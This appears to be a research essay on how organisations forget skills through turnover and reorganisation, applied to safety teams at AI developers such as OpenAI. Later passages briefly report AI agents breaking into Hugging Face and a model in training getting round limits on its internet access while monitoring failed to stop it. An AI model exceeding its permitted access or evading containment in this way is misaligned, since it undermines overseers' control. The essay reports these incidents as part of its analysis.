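Benkard estimates that about 70 percent of the experience with the older model carried over to the new version, the L-1011-500, so the first one took around 25 percent more labour than the older model would have at that point. The two planes shared plants, a production line and most of their design, and Benkard treats 70 percent as an upper limit on what would carry over to an entirely different aircraft.

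Benkard believes that turnover caused much of the forgetting, because Lockheed's contract with its machinists' union let senior workers claim vacancies and, during layoffs, displace more junior ones. A single opening could lead to moves in as many as ten positions, and each person who moved had to learn new work. Most of those people would still have been at Lockheed. The explanation is plausible, but the study did not test it because Benkard had no employment records.

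The Minneapolis Fed's *Is forgetting a problem* describes an article in which Morris Kleiner, Jerry Nickelsburg and Adam Pilarski argue that other researchers have overstated how much organisations forget. They think more detailed data and a fuller model of production can explain the drops in productivity more simply.

In *The Acquisition, Transfer, and Depreciation of Knowledge in Service Organizations* (1995), Eric Darr, Argote and Epple studied a year and a half of weekly data from 36 Pennsylvania pizza stores with ten different owners. The cost of a pizza fell as a store gained experience, but the store kept only about 83 percent of that experience from one week to the next, and so lost roughly half of it in a month. Benkard notes that Lockheed retained much more per month than the pizza stores or the shipyards in the 1990 study. The working paper by Epple, Argote and Darr (1995) reports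 that lessons spread only between stores with the same owner. According to López and Suñé's *Turnover-induced Forgetting*, Darr and colleagues could not confirm that staff turnover lowered productivity, although they suggested it as one possible cause.

Steven Levitt, John List and Chad Syverson came closer to a direct test in *Toward an Understanding of Learning by Doing* (2013), which tracked defects at a car assembly plant as it started building new models. Defects per car fell by roughly 70 percent in the first two months. Some weeks after the start, the plant added a second shift with different workers, and its defect rate began at about the level the first shift had reached by then. If the knowledge had resided in the first shift's workers, the second shift should have started with a high defect rate and improved gradually.

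Levitt, List and Syverson concluded that workers had helped to find the problems but that most of the resulting knowledge ended up in the plant's equipment and organisation. This suggests that an employer can keep much of what its staff learn. However, the study did not quite test the effect of departures, because the first shift still worked at the plant and could fix problems or answer questions. A plant that replaced its first shift all at once might have done worse.

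### Separating leavers from rusty stayers

Most of these studies could not settle whether turnover mattered because they had data on firms, not on individual workers. *On the Determinants of Organizational Forgetting* (David and Brachet, 2011) explains the problem. Suppose that the experience of a worker who stays keeps a fraction λ of its value each month, and that the experience of one who leaves keeps a smaller fraction γ, through the notes, routines and trained colleagues left behind. A study with only firm-level data has to assume that λ and γ are equal, so it counts a mechanic who left last spring as contributing as much as an equally experienced one who still works there.

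With records of individuals, a researcher can estimate λ and γ separately. If new employees learn as usefully as old ones, the two causes divide the forgetting like this:

turnover's share = (λ − γ) / (1 − γ)

skill decay's share = (1 − λ) / (1 − γ)

For example, suppose experience loses 2 percent of its value a month when an employee stays and 6 percent when the employee leaves. Turnover then accounts for 4 of the 6 points, or two thirds, and ordinary rustiness accounts for the rest.

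David and Brachet applied their method to every trauma-related ambulance run in Mississippi between 1991 and 2005. Ambulance work suited them because they could attribute each performance to particular paramedics. They found both kinds of forgetting, and turnover had twice the effect of skill decay. In this setting, then, about a third of the loss came from paramedics who had stayed.

Ambulance companies may be unusually vulnerable to turnover. They have to send the nearest crew, so they cannot give the hardest cases to their most experienced paramedics, and David and Brachet think this makes it harder for the organisation to make up for what it loses. An employer with more choice about who does what could perhaps limit the harm. David and Brachet also warn that remedies can conflict, because flexible schedules may persuade people to stay, but strict ones may do more to prevent the long idle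 periods in which skills fade.

An organisation can become less skilled on average without anyone leaving. López and Suñé spent a year recording who worked each shift on a line that cut salted codfish. About three permanent employees normally did the job, but at the seasonal peak six to ten people did, many of them temporary. The cutters worked beside a fast-moving saw, so beginners were slow, and the line's productivity fell even as its cumulative output grew.

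López and Suñé call this forgetting because the workers' average experience fell. Dilution would be a better word, since the veterans knew as much as before. The difference matters to a company deciding what to do, because dilution mostly reverses as newcomers learn, provided they stay and somebody has time to teach them.

Procedures can also reduce the harm from turnover. Zeynep Ton and Robert Huckman used 48 months of data from the stores of a large American retail chain in *Managing the Impact of Employee Turnover on Performance* (2008). On average, stores with more turnover had lower profit margins and worse customer service. But the harm was concentrated in stores whose managers tolerated deviations from the chain's standard procedures, and higher turnover did no measurable damage in stores that enforced those procedures. Some of this difference could arise because managers who enforce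 procedures are also better in other ways. The result fits the car plant, where the knowledge was in the system rather than the workers. Ton and Huckman limit their advice to work that consists of repeating known tasks.

### How turnover can add knowledge

A pizza store already knows what a good pizza is. In work where nobody yet knows the right answer, new people can bring something that the organisation lacks. James March set out the argument in *Exploration and Exploitation in Organizational Learning* (1991), using a simulation simple enough to describe in full:

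1. Reality consists of a list of 30 facts, each of which is either +1 or −1 at random.
2. Fifty members each hold a belief about every fact: +1, −1, or 0 for no opinion. They start with random beliefs.
3. The organisation has an official set of beliefs, which March calls its code. It starts with no opinions.
4. In every round, a member who disagrees with the code about a fact adopts the code's view with probability p1. This represents training and socialisation.
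5. In the same round, the code learns from the members who are right about more facts than it is. It moves towards the majority view among them, and the more lopsided the majority, the more likely it is to change.
6. March scores the code by the share of facts it has right.

In the fifth step, if k more of these better-informed members disagree with the code on some fact than agree with it, the code stays unchanged on that fact with probability (1 − p2)^k. With p2 at 0.5 and k at 3, it changes 87.5 percent of the time.

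In March's simulation, an organisation without turnover stops learning once everyone believes the same things, even if some of those beliefs are wrong. Members who learn quickly from the organisation's code make this worse, because they drop their own views, including correct ones, before those views can be added to the code. The organisation therefore ends up better informed when its members learn slowly.

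March then lets each member leave with some probability in every round and brings in a replacement with random beliefs. Moderate turnover improves the code when members learn from it quickly, but turnover only does harm when they learn slowly, because there is already plenty of disagreement to learn from. Turnover can help even though newcomers know less on average than the people they replace, because most of what the veterans know is already in the code, and a newcomer may happen to be right about something that everyone else has wrong.

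Turnover is even more valuable when reality changes. In March's model, if the facts change occasionally, an organisation with stable membership settles on a set of beliefs and then becomes steadily more wrong without anyone noticing. A small, continuing intake of newcomers keeps it learning.

Whether this applies to a real organisation depends on a few of March's assumptions. Everyone in the model is equally likely to leave. If the people who resign are mostly those who disagree with the official view, their departure removes the disagreement that makes turnover useful. The code also learns from the members who are right, whereas a real company may listen to whoever is senior or agreeable. Finally, the members hold only beliefs about separate facts. The model therefore leaves out skills that take years to learn and knowledge that works only in combination with a colleague's, which are much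 of what a real organisation loses when somebody leaves.

### Failed rockets and forgotten warheads

Hours per aircraft measure efficiency, not safety. Peter Madsen and Vinit Desai studied something closer to safety in *Failing to Learn?* (2010), which examined orbital rocket launches and measured experience of past successes separately from experience of past failures. Organisations learned more from failures than from successes, and they forgot the lessons of failures more slowly. Madsen and Desai counted launches rather than staff, so the study does not show whether turnover caused the forgetting.

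The result makes sense because a rocket explosion leads to an investigation, a report and usually a design change, while a successful launch mainly persuades people that what they did was fine. It also suggests that an organisation that has gone a long time without a failure may be relying on knowledge that is older and less durable than you would expect from its record. Studying small failures thoroughly might help refresh that knowledge.

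Nuclear weapons laboratories have the opposite problem, because their designers get very little practice. In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995), Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi used the historical record and interviews with bomb designers to argue that design depends heavily on judgement, which people learn by working with experienced designers and seeing their own predictions tested. If designing stopped for a generation, that judgement would be lost even though the documents survived, and a country that wanted new weapons would have to partly reinvent them.

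MacKenzie and Spinardi's evidence includes the difficulty of copying the early bombs. Britain took more than five years to test a bomb after deciding to build one, even though British scientists had worked on the wartime American project. Britain spent much of that time building reactors and other plant, so the delay can't all be put down to gaps in the scientists' knowledge. MacKenzie and Spinardi also accept that reinventing nuclear weapons would be easier than inventing them, if only because everyone would know that it could be done.

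The United States later lost a smaller piece of this knowledge by accident. Fogbank is the code name of a classified material that a plant in Tennessee made for some American warheads until 1989. When the government needed more Fogbank to refurbish an old warhead, it could not make any. The Government Accountability Office reported in 2009 that the responsible agency had kept few records of the process and that almost all the staff who understood it had retired or left. The problem delayed the refurbishment by at least a year.

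According to an account from Los Alamos National Laboratory in the same year, engineers rebuilt the process from the available records, but the new material was not right. They found that the old process had depended on an impurity in one of the ingredients, which modern purification removed. The original workers had not known that the impurity mattered, so better records and a full set of exit interviews would probably not have preserved this information.

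### What carries over to AI research

Nobody can estimate λ for an AI safety team as Benkard did for Lockheed, because the team has no measure equivalent to hours per aircraft. A red team that finds fewer jailbreaks this year may have lost skill, or the model may be better defended. A team that runs more evaluations per person may have become more efficient or less careful. At the Liberty shipyards, output per worker rose while the ships became more likely to crack, and a safety team that counted only completed tests could miss a similar decline in quality.

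The monthly rates do not carry over either, because they come from manual production, and which one applies makes a large difference. In the previous section's model, safety knowledge would grow until it removed nearly nine tenths of the hazard at Benkard's 4 percent, but only about a third at 20 percent, which is in the middle of the 1990 shipyard range.

There is more reason to think that AI developers forget at all. Benkard suggested that forgetting might matter in industries that share three traits with aircraft, ships and franchises: the work is labour-intensive, individual workers do much of the learning, and turnover is relatively high. Benkard stressed that nobody had tested this idea. Safety research clearly depends on individual learning in the same way. It fits the first trait less closely because it needs a great deal of computing power as well as labour.

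Some safety work is repetitive enough for the factory evidence to be a fair guide. Rerunning old jailbreak tests on a new model, or putting every model through the same checks before internal use, is fairly similar to inspecting cars. Turnover should do limited damage to this work if the team enforces its procedures and keeps its tests in working order. Even then, Fogbank is a reason for caution. A model's good behaviour might depend on some feature of its training data that nobody noticed, and a successor team following the written procedure could remove that feature while cleaning the data and lose the behaviour.

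Deciding which threats to test for, or whether to believe a surprising result, is more like designing warheads. People learn it from experienced colleagues and from finding out whether they were right, and a developer may face a given question only once per model. Procedures help less with these judgements, so losing a few people could do more harm than the retail study suggests.

Individual skill decay probably explains less of the forgetting in safety research than in ambulance work. According to David and Brachet, skills decay most in tasks with a fixed sequence of steps, and research has few of those. If researchers who stay forget relatively little, turnover would explain a larger share of organisational forgetting than the two thirds it explains in ambulance work. This is an inference from other occupations, and checking it would require records of individual safety researchers.

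March's argument also applies better to research than to making pizza. AI models change quickly, and safety teams may share mistaken beliefs about them, so newcomers with different ideas have more to offer than they would in a settled trade. A developer can get those ideas by hiring without losing anyone, although this dilutes the team's experience. Suppose a team of 20 has an average of three years' experience. If five typical members leave and five beginners replace them, the average falls to 2.25 years. If nobody leaves and the team hires ten beginners, the average falls further, to two years, but the team keeps all 60 years of experience and has two veterans to teach each newcomer.

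## Departures of safety staff from frontier developers

Frontier developers do not publish how many safety staff leave each year, though the number would be useful if turnover causes most organisational forgetting, as it did among Mississippi's ambulance crews. The public record consists mainly of a former employee's estimate for OpenAI in 2024, a few tallies by journalists, and many news stories about individuals.

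### About 14 people out of 30

In August 2024, *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024) reported an estimate that, of about 30 people who had worked on AGI safety at OpenAI, about 16 remained. The estimate came from Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who joined the company in 2022 and quit in April 2024. He thought the exits were uncoordinated and that people were "individually giving up".

Kokotajlo had left four months before he gave these figures, and he was a public critic of the company. But lists of named leavers match his count fairly well. Goldman lists ten, including both heads of the Superalignment team, which worked on controlling AI much more intelligent than people. In May Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent* had listed eight, two of whom OpenAI had reportedly fired. The lists have two names in common, so together they identify 16 people, slightly more than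 Kokotajlo's 14. Some of them, such as OpenAI's chief scientist and a policy researcher, may not have belonged to the group of 30 he described.

The figure of 30 is harder to check, but it is believable because Superalignment alone had about 20 members. It excludes people who worked on the safety of existing models, although Goldman points out that AGI safety researchers had also devised some of the best ways of controlling those models. OpenAI told Goldman that it was proud of its safety record, which neither confirms nor contradicts the count.

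To compare this with forgetting rates in other industries, we can assume that the 14 left at a steady rate between January and August, which means the group lost about 7.6 percent of its remaining members each month. If everyone knew the same amount and leavers took all of it with them, the group's knowledge shrank at the same rate, nearly twice as fast as Lockheed's did. If half of what they knew remained in documents, code and colleagues' memories, the loss was about 3.3 percent a month. Nobody has measured how much remained. These eight months also included the end of Superalignment, so neither figure is a reliable estimate of OpenAI's normal rate, let alone the industry's.

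Kokotajlo's count follows the original 30 people and ignores anyone OpenAI hired, so it measures gross departures. The net change in the number of safety staff could have been much smaller. A developer that replaced all 14 people who left would have as many staff as before, but the new staff would not have the experience of testing the earlier models. Safety knowledge therefore depends heavily on how many long-serving staff remain.

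David Robinson led the writing of OpenAI's launch safety reports until he resigned in the autumn of 2026. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) quotes him as saying that, after three and a half years, he was "among the longest-tenured employees at the company". If so, few of OpenAI's current staff can have worked on GPT-4, which came out in March 2023. His remark is not by itself evidence of high turnover, because a company that hires fast enough can reach this position without losing anybody.

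Transformer also made a narrower count of the ten people, excluding administrative and communications staff, who had contributed to a December 2023 post announcing Superalignment's research grants. Three of them were still at OpenAI the following May. One of the three, Collin Burns, had left by August. Another, Aleksander Mądry, had headed Preparedness, the team responsible for catastrophic risks. According to Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly*, OpenAI moved him in July 2024 to work on AI reasoning. A count of departures from OpenAI would not include Mądry, although he had left Preparedness.

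Nobody seems to have published a comparable count of OpenAI's safety staff since 2024, or one for any other frontier developer. Company-wide retention rates are a poor substitute because they don't separate safety researchers from other staff.

### Three heads of safety systems

Lilian Weng led safety systems at OpenAI until 2024, when Johannes Heidecke took over. Heidecke had joined the company in 2021, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Safety Boss Resigns in Latest Executive Departure* (2026). In July 2026, after about two years in the post, he announced that he was leaving. The Next Web reported that Saachi Jain became interim head while OpenAI looked for a permanent successor.

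Heidecke's two years were a fairly long time at OpenAI's pace. Robinson oversaw the safety reports for 12 frontier-model launches, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’*. Even spread over his full three and a half years there, that is one launch every three or four months. At that rate, Heidecke would have seen about seven launches through, so he could apply what he learned from one model to several later ones. His successor has that experience only to the extent that she shared in the work or he passed it on.

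Both successors came from inside the company, which should have made the handovers easier. Engadget's *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization* notes that Jain had led safety teams before, so she presumably knew which colleagues to ask about which problems. OpenAI does not appear to have described either handover in public, so outsiders cannot tell how long the old and new heads worked together or whether Heidecke recorded the reasons for his main decisions.

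The second handover, from Heidecke to Jain, came shortly before OpenAI confirmed that its agents had broken into the AI company Hugging Face, so Jain faced a major incident almost immediately. In August Axios relayed a report that Weng was about to rejoin OpenAI to work on AI that improves itself. The company may regain one former head of safety systems soon after losing another, though in a different role and with knowledge of OpenAI's models that is nearly two years old.

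Leadership of Preparedness changed faster. Mądry led it for about seven months after OpenAI launched it in December 2023, by Obsolete's dates, and his successor, Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, led it until the spring of 2025. Candela then became an intern on a healthcare team at OpenAI because, he said, he wanted to get back to building things. OpenAI's spokesperson said that he had been closely involved in preparing the next version of the Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for handling catastrophic risks. At least some of what he knew was therefore written down before he moved on.

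After Candela, OpenAI put all safety governance under a committee called the Safety Advisory Group, whose leaders serve one-year terms. An OpenAI spokesperson said the rotation was meant to balance continuity of knowledge with fresh perspectives. This resembles March's case for a small, steady intake of newcomers. A committee suits this purpose because the other members can remember earlier decisions when the leader changes, but only if those members stay. OpenAI went back to having one person lead Preparedness in 2026, when it hired a new head.

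### The exits of 2026

Developers lost very different amounts of safety knowledge in the departures that made news in 2026. Sandhini Agarwal's departure from OpenAI was probably among the largest losses. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* reported that Agarwal, who had led safety teams there, left in July. In the spring of 2025, Obsolete had described Agarwal as a five-year veteran and chair of the Safety Advisory Group. Someone in that position sees how the company weighs evidence before a release, which is hard to learn from the published reports. Agarwal had been at OpenAI for about six years and Heidecke for about five, so the company lost about eleven years of experience when both left that summer.

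Joshua Achiam left OpenAI that July as well. Until February he had led the seven-person mission alignment team, which worked to keep AGI development consistent with the company's founding mission. When OpenAI disbanded the team, Achiam told the newsletter Platformer that the team's research was "wrapping up" and that he would become chief futurist, according to Tech Brew's *One exit after another*. The team's work was not closely related to testing models, so his departure probably took away less of the knowledge needed to repeat a safety test.

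Mrinank Sharma, who headed Anthropic's Safeguards Research team, resigned in February with a letter warning that "the world is in peril". He gave no specific reason for leaving in it, but wrote that he had repeatedly seen how hard it was to let values govern actions. Much of the coverage treated him as one of the company's leading safety figures. Anthropic told CNN that he was neither its head of safety nor in charge of its broader safeguards.

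Another Anthropic researcher, Jacob Coxon, quit in September. The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* compares Coxon's prediction to that of Geoffrey Irving, a former OpenAI employee who puts the chance of human extinction from AI at around 50 percent. The coverage was about Coxon's warning rather than his work, so it is impossible to say what Anthropic lost when he left.

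Two of xAI's co-founders, Tony Wu and Jimmy Ba, left within about a day of each other in February, after which half of the founders remained. CNN counted at least five other staff who announced their exits that week. Elon Musk said xAI had reorganised to grow faster and had parted ways with some people. CNN did not identify any of those leaving as safety staff, so the exits are evidence of high turnover at xAI but not specifically of lost safety knowledge.

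Comparable facts about Google DeepMind and Meta are even scarcer. Fortune (2026) reported in August that Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, was stepping down. Google had lost two of its best-known researchers, Noam Shazeer and John Jumper, to rivals the month before, and several of Meta's expensive recruits left soon after they arrived, according to Axios' article on the talent wars. None of these were primarily safety staff. There appears to be no public count of safety departures at either company, which does not mean they lose fewer people than OpenAI.

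### The dismissals of October 2026

Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI fired three safety and alignment researchers: Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. The researchers and the company give different reasons for the firings.

Korbak says that OpenAI's head of safety called him into a meeting and told him the company no longer trusted him, and that a security guard then took his badge and walked him out. In his post, which The Indian Express (2026) reproduced, he says the only reason he got was how he had communicated with METR, a non-profit that evaluates risks from AI. Nobody put this in writing or told him what he had said wrong. Korbak had been the main technical contact for METR's inquiry into the Hugging Face break-in, so talking to METR was his job. He believes OpenAI really fired him because he had spent months warning that it was losing the ability to monitor its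 agents' reasoning.

Balesni had also helped investigate the break-in. He wrote that OpenAI accused him in his exit call of speaking too much to outside safety organisations. He took this as an accusation that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denies. The researchers' joint letter, cited in Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), says that Balesni was working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems monitorable and took care to remove sensitive details from material before sharing it.

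Wang says that OpenAI fired her for accessing an executive's email, and her account does not concern METR. According to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, which carries an NPR report, she said that she had once needed the inbox for work and could not get the IT department to remove her access afterwards. Wang had also promoted "pacing", which means slowing the development of the most advanced AI so that safety work can catch up.

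OpenAI says an investigation found that all three had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information. It told NPR that they had done so more than once and that the misconduct went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. In a public note, its research leaders referred to a significant breach of trust that the researchers' letter does not mention. They also said that OpenAI does not fire people for raising concerns, that they had appreciated the three researchers' willingness to challenge ideas, and that they were about to sign contracts with outside safety assessors.

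Both accounts could be partly true. Talking to METR may have been Korbak's job, and he may still have told METR something that OpenAI's rules did not allow. In their letter, the researchers ask OpenAI to state clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations, which suggests that the rules were unclear, at least to them. Wang's own account also gives some support to OpenAI's statement that the case was not only about contact with an outside evaluator.

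OpenAI has not described the information involved, which would help most in assessing the case. Achiam, who had left by then, made the same complaint, according to 爱范儿's Chinese technology article *OpenAI元老的一封离职信，揭开了奥特曼最不想承认的真相* (2026). He did not think safety researchers should be free to disclose any technical secret they like, but he thought the kind of information was crucial to whether such a damaging step was justified. In *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, Mowshowitz (writing as thezvi) accepts that OpenAI may have legal and ethical reasons for keeping quiet. He also reports that most outsiders who discussed the case believed the researchers, but this is not strong evidence because they had not seen OpenAI's investigation either. METR declined to comment on the firings.

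Whoever is right, OpenAI lost Korbak, the person who knew most about its side of METR's inquiry. METR and Redwood Research had examined internal records of the break-in and published their findings, but Korbak would remember which records they asked for, what they had trouble interpreting and which questions they never got to. METR's staff also know some of this. Balesni might have been able to fill some of the gaps at OpenAI, but the company fired him at the same time.

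The way these employees left made the loss of knowledge worse. An employee who resigns on good terms usually has some time to hand over work, and may answer former colleagues' questions for months afterwards. Korbak left the building without a chance to explain his files to anyone, and OpenAI would find it hard to ask him for help after accusing him of a breach of trust.

Some of the researchers' knowledge is public. Korbak and Balesni were lead authors on an influential paper about monitoring models through their chain of thought, and OpenAI has published evaluations on the subject. The company's staff can still use that work. They might find it harder to replace Balesni's contacts at other developers and outside organisations, who agreed to work with him and may be warier of his successor.

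The firings could also affect people who stayed. The three researchers wrote that their former colleagues had become afraid to speak and to work as they had before. OpenAI would presumably dispute this, since it has said that it encourages such debates. If the researchers are right, OpenAI's remaining staff will learn less from outside evaluators.

### Robinson's case against trial and error

Robinson resigned in the same period, though TechCrunch reported no connection with the dismissals. He explained his decision in an Atlantic article on 3 October, *I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken*. He had helped draft the Preparedness Framework and overseen the launch reports, so he knew the company's safety process about as well as anyone.

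Robinson argues against iterative deployment, which, he wrote, "by its very nature, guarantees periodic failures". In his view, the failures get bigger as systems become more capable, and eventually one could be an irreversible loss of control, after which nobody could apply the lesson. He concludes that "the time for trial and error is over".

In an interview carried by WBOI's *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture* (2026), Robinson said that iterative deployment had worked well for chatbots. But agents now take actions in the world, and he thought much more rigour was needed than even a few months earlier.

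Robinson traces the problem to a culture that "starts with unimpeded optimism about being able to solve problems as they arise", as quoted in Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’*. One of his examples is a model in training that got round limits on its internet access after OpenAI had strengthened its security in response to the Hugging Face incident. The monitoring system alerted staff but did not automatically shut the model down as it should have, according to Globes' Hebrew account of the essay, *בכיר נוסף עוזב את OpenAI ומזהיר*.

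Robinson argues that AI companies should rely more on safety expertise from other fields, and that they should not build significantly more capable systems until new science can show that those systems will make safe choices when nobody is watching. The main thing he wants them to adopt from aviation and nuclear power is redundancy. If a tired aircraft mechanic ticks the wrong box, other checks prevent a crash, and Robinson thinks AI developers have few comparable safeguards.

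Aviation and nuclear power acquired much of their expertise through their own failures. Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken* attributes their lessons to disasters that killed thousands of people. An AI developer can adopt the general principle of redundancy without repeating those disasters, but it cannot learn from those industries how a particular AI model will fail, which is presumably why Robinson also asks for new science.

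OpenAI replied that it makes sure its models do not become more capable than it can safely manage, and that it pauses training or holds models back when it needs to slow down. It has done both in 2026, which shows that it will sometimes act on a warning. This does not fully address Robinson's concern, because the company paused after things had gone wrong and he wants the protection in place beforehand.

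Robinson's criticism of OpenAI would apply even to a company that never forgot a lesson, because a lesson from a failure always comes after the failure. Though he did not say so in the NPR interview, his argument implies that a developer that took redundancy seriously would make sure at least two people understood each important safety test and each outside inquiry. OpenAI could then have lost Korbak, for whatever reason, with much less harm.

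### From departures to lost knowledge

News stories are a poor sample of departures. Journalists write about people who were senior, criticised their employer or left a famous company, and they sometimes overstate a leaver's role, as happened with Sharma. Gizmodo joked that a head of safety at OpenAI is pretty much always leaving, but admitted that it was defining safety leadership loosely. An engineer who maintained the scoring programs for three years and left quietly would not make the news, yet losing that engineer might harm the next round of tests more than a manager's well-publicised resignation.

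Even senior moves can go unnoticed. OpenAI did not publicly announce that it had replaced Mądry, and Candela's move became public through his LinkedIn page weeks after it happened. The press therefore overstates some losses and misses others, and these errors may not cancel out.

High turnover is also normal in this industry, as Tech Brew noted in its account of the February exits, and researchers without safety jobs left Google and Meta in 2026 too. An unnamed source told Axios that the wave of executive exits from OpenAI that summer was a long-overdue clearing out of underperformers. Showing that the safety teams were losing people unusually fast would require departure figures for both safety staff and other researchers at the same company.

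However, even if departures are ordinary turnover rather than protest, they can still do harm, because somebody who leaves for a better salary takes away just as much knowledge as somebody who leaves on principle. Readers quoted by 爱范儿 demanded that people who publish resignation essays disclose how much company stock they had sold. Kokotajlo, by contrast, gave up his equity so that he could criticise OpenAI freely. Such details help in judging a leaver's sincerity, but they do not affect how much knowledge the employer loses.

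Replacement hiring matters more, because a larger team can run more tests and learn faster, which could outweigh the loss of what the leavers knew. OpenAI has filled the top safety jobs, sometimes with experienced insiders, and it may have hired many more safety researchers than it lost. In the model set out earlier, this would mean a higher rate of learning alongside a higher rate of forgetting. But a new head of Preparedness cannot simply resume where Candela stopped, and hiring figures would not measure how much the new team had to work out again.

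Departures can also cause more departures. TweakTown's *OpenAI safety researcher quits amid safety concerns about a human-level AI* reported that Rosie Campbell, a safety researcher, complained when she announced her resignation from OpenAI about how the culture had changed since many important people left. If this is common, exits will come in clusters. Clusters are especially harmful because the colleagues who could have covered for one leaver go too, and the team has less time to train successors than it would if exits were evenly spaced.

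Finally, some people left because their company was already ignoring them. Jan Leike, who co-led Superalignment, said when he resigned that his team had struggled to get computing power and that he had long disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about priorities. Kokotajlo said that people who worked on AGI safety were increasingly marginalised. According to Tom's Hardware, Robinson considered staying to press for change from inside but decided that the pace of work made this nearly impossible.

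When a company loses safety staff whose advice it was not taking, its decisions may hardly change in the short run. Their resignations are better evidence of its priorities than of lost knowledge. But that knowledge could still have been useful later. A serious incident can make managers willing to listen, and by then the person who gave the original warning may be working somewhere else.

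## Dissolved and reorganised safety teams

OpenAI has dissolved three safety teams since 2024 and merged its safety organisation into research. The Financial Times reported that it had also dissolved a fourth team, which OpenAI denies. Many of the people involved kept their jobs. How much knowledge OpenAI lost depends on how much of the teams' knowledge their members could still use once they no longer worked together.

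### What a group loses when it breaks up

A team that breaks up loses its unwritten standards as well as the use of its members' knowledge of who knows what. After arguing over several models, five evaluators may agree that a suspiciously low score needs another week of attempts before anyone reports it. If the company moves each of them to a different product team, each will be the only person there who expects the extra week, and most will probably give it up under deadline pressure.

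A standing team is responsible for certain questions even when no manager has asked them lately, which is easy to overlook in a reorganisation. Suppose one group studies whether models could help with biological attacks and with cyberattacks, and the company splits it into a biology group and a cyber group. Both continue their own tests, but neither is now responsible for asking whether a model could break into a laboratory's computers to get what it needs for a weapon. No document will record that the question has lapsed, because nobody decided to drop it. A former OpenAI employee described similar confusion to Obsolete in 2025, saying that safety procedures were so siloed that the employee could not tell what the company had promised or who was working on it.

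### Radios, software projects and flight crews

Psychologists have tested the value of keeping a group together. In *Group Versus Individual Training and Group-Performance*, Liang, Moreland and Argote (1995) trained some people in groups and others individually to assemble a transistor radio. A week later, everyone had to recall the procedure and build a radio in a group of three. People who had trained in a group stayed in it, while the rest joined new groups. The groups that had trained together remembered more of the procedure and built better radios.

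Liang and colleagues used videotapes of the groups to find out why training together helped. They looked at whether members specialised in remembering different parts of the job, worked together smoothly and trusted each other's knowledge of the radio. These are signs of a transactive memory system (a group's knowledge of who knows what), which accounted for most of the benefit.

In a later experiment, Richard Moreland and colleagues tested whether people who trained in groups had simply learned how to work in a group. They trained some people in groups, then scrambled the groups before the test. The scrambled groups did no better than people who had trained alone. The experiment closely resembles a reorganisation, because the participants kept their training and only their partners changed.

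Moreland and Larissa Myaskovsky (2000) may have found an easy remedy. They trained people separately, then gave each new group written information about what its members were good at. These groups did about as well as groups that had trained together. A developer that breaks up a team could likewise write down who knows what and give the list to everyone's new colleagues. Such a list would be harder to write for a safety team, because it may take years to find out whether an evaluator has good judgement, whereas an experimenter can judge people's skill by inspecting the radios they built.

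Keeping part of a team together can also cause problems. In an experiment by Kyle Lewis and colleagues (2007), some groups lost a few members and gained new ones. The remaining members kept dividing up the work as before, although this no longer suited the group, and performance suffered. The problem went away when, before they started, the experimenters asked them to think about what they collectively knew.

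Safety staff need to apply what they learned from one model to the next, but the radio experiments did not test that kind of transfer. *Transactive Memory Systems, Learning, and Learning Transfer* tested something closer and found that groups were more likely to grasp the general principles of a subject if they already had a transactive memory system and had done two tasks in that subject. If safety research works the same way, a team that has tested two models together should be better at deciding what to test on a third than equally experienced people who have never worked together. In their review of the field, Lewis and Herndon (2011) report that laboratory and field studies have consistently linked these systems to better group performance.

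The field evidence includes a large study of Wipro, a software services company based in Bangalore. Huckman, Staats and Upton (2009), in *Team Familiarity, Role Experience, and Performance*, measured how often the members of each project team had worked together before. For a team of N people,

familiarity = (past shared projects, added up over all pairs) / (N × (N − 1) / 2)

The bottom line is the number of pairs, so familiarity is the number of projects that an average pair has shared.

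*The Hidden Benefits of Keeping Teams Intact* (Huckman and Staats, 2013) describes a study of 1,004 projects and 11,376 employees that measured team familiarity by counting the projects members had shared over the previous three years. When familiarity rose by 50 percent, defects fell by 19 percent and deviations from budget by 30 percent. Years at the company did not consistently predict a team's performance, although years in a particular role did. The study was observational, and managers may keep successful teams together, which would make familiarity look more useful than it is.

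By this formula, a reorganisation can sharply reduce a team's familiarity even if nobody resigns. Suppose ten safety researchers have worked together on four models, so their familiarity is 4. The company splits them into two groups of five and adds five strangers to each group. Only 10 of the 45 pairs in each new team have worked together, so familiarity falls to about 0.9. If two of the ten had instead resigned and been replaced, familiarity would have fallen only to about 2.5. The formula doesn't measure what individuals know, however, and after a split the company can still ask all ten researchers.

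The harm also depends on what the team's members do next. *Familiarity, Complexity, and Team Performance in Geographically Distributed Software Development* found that knowing the task and knowing one's teammates partly substitute for each other. A cyber specialist who goes on testing cyber capabilities in a new department should therefore cope better than one who also has to learn a new subject. The same study found that familiarity matters more in teams that are large or spread over several places. *Unpacking Team Familiarity* found that a manager's familiarity with the staff has different effects from the staff's familiarity with each other, so replacing a team's head does not have the same effect as scattering its members.

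Huckman and Staats also report that 73 percent of commercial aviation incidents happen on a crew's first day of flying together, but this figure is hard to interpret without knowing what share of all flights are first days. A NASA study they mention is more persuasive because it compared crews directly. Tired crews who knew each other made about half as many errors as rested crews who did not.

Most of this research concerns fairly routine work. Huckman and Staats warn that familiarity may not improve more innovative work, where new people bring fresh ideas, and that some teams go stale. A safety team that has run the same kinds of test for years might benefit from being reorganised. The studies more strongly support keeping people together for jobs that depend heavily on coordination, such as running a known set of evaluations under time pressure.

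### OpenAI's teams from 2023 to early 2026

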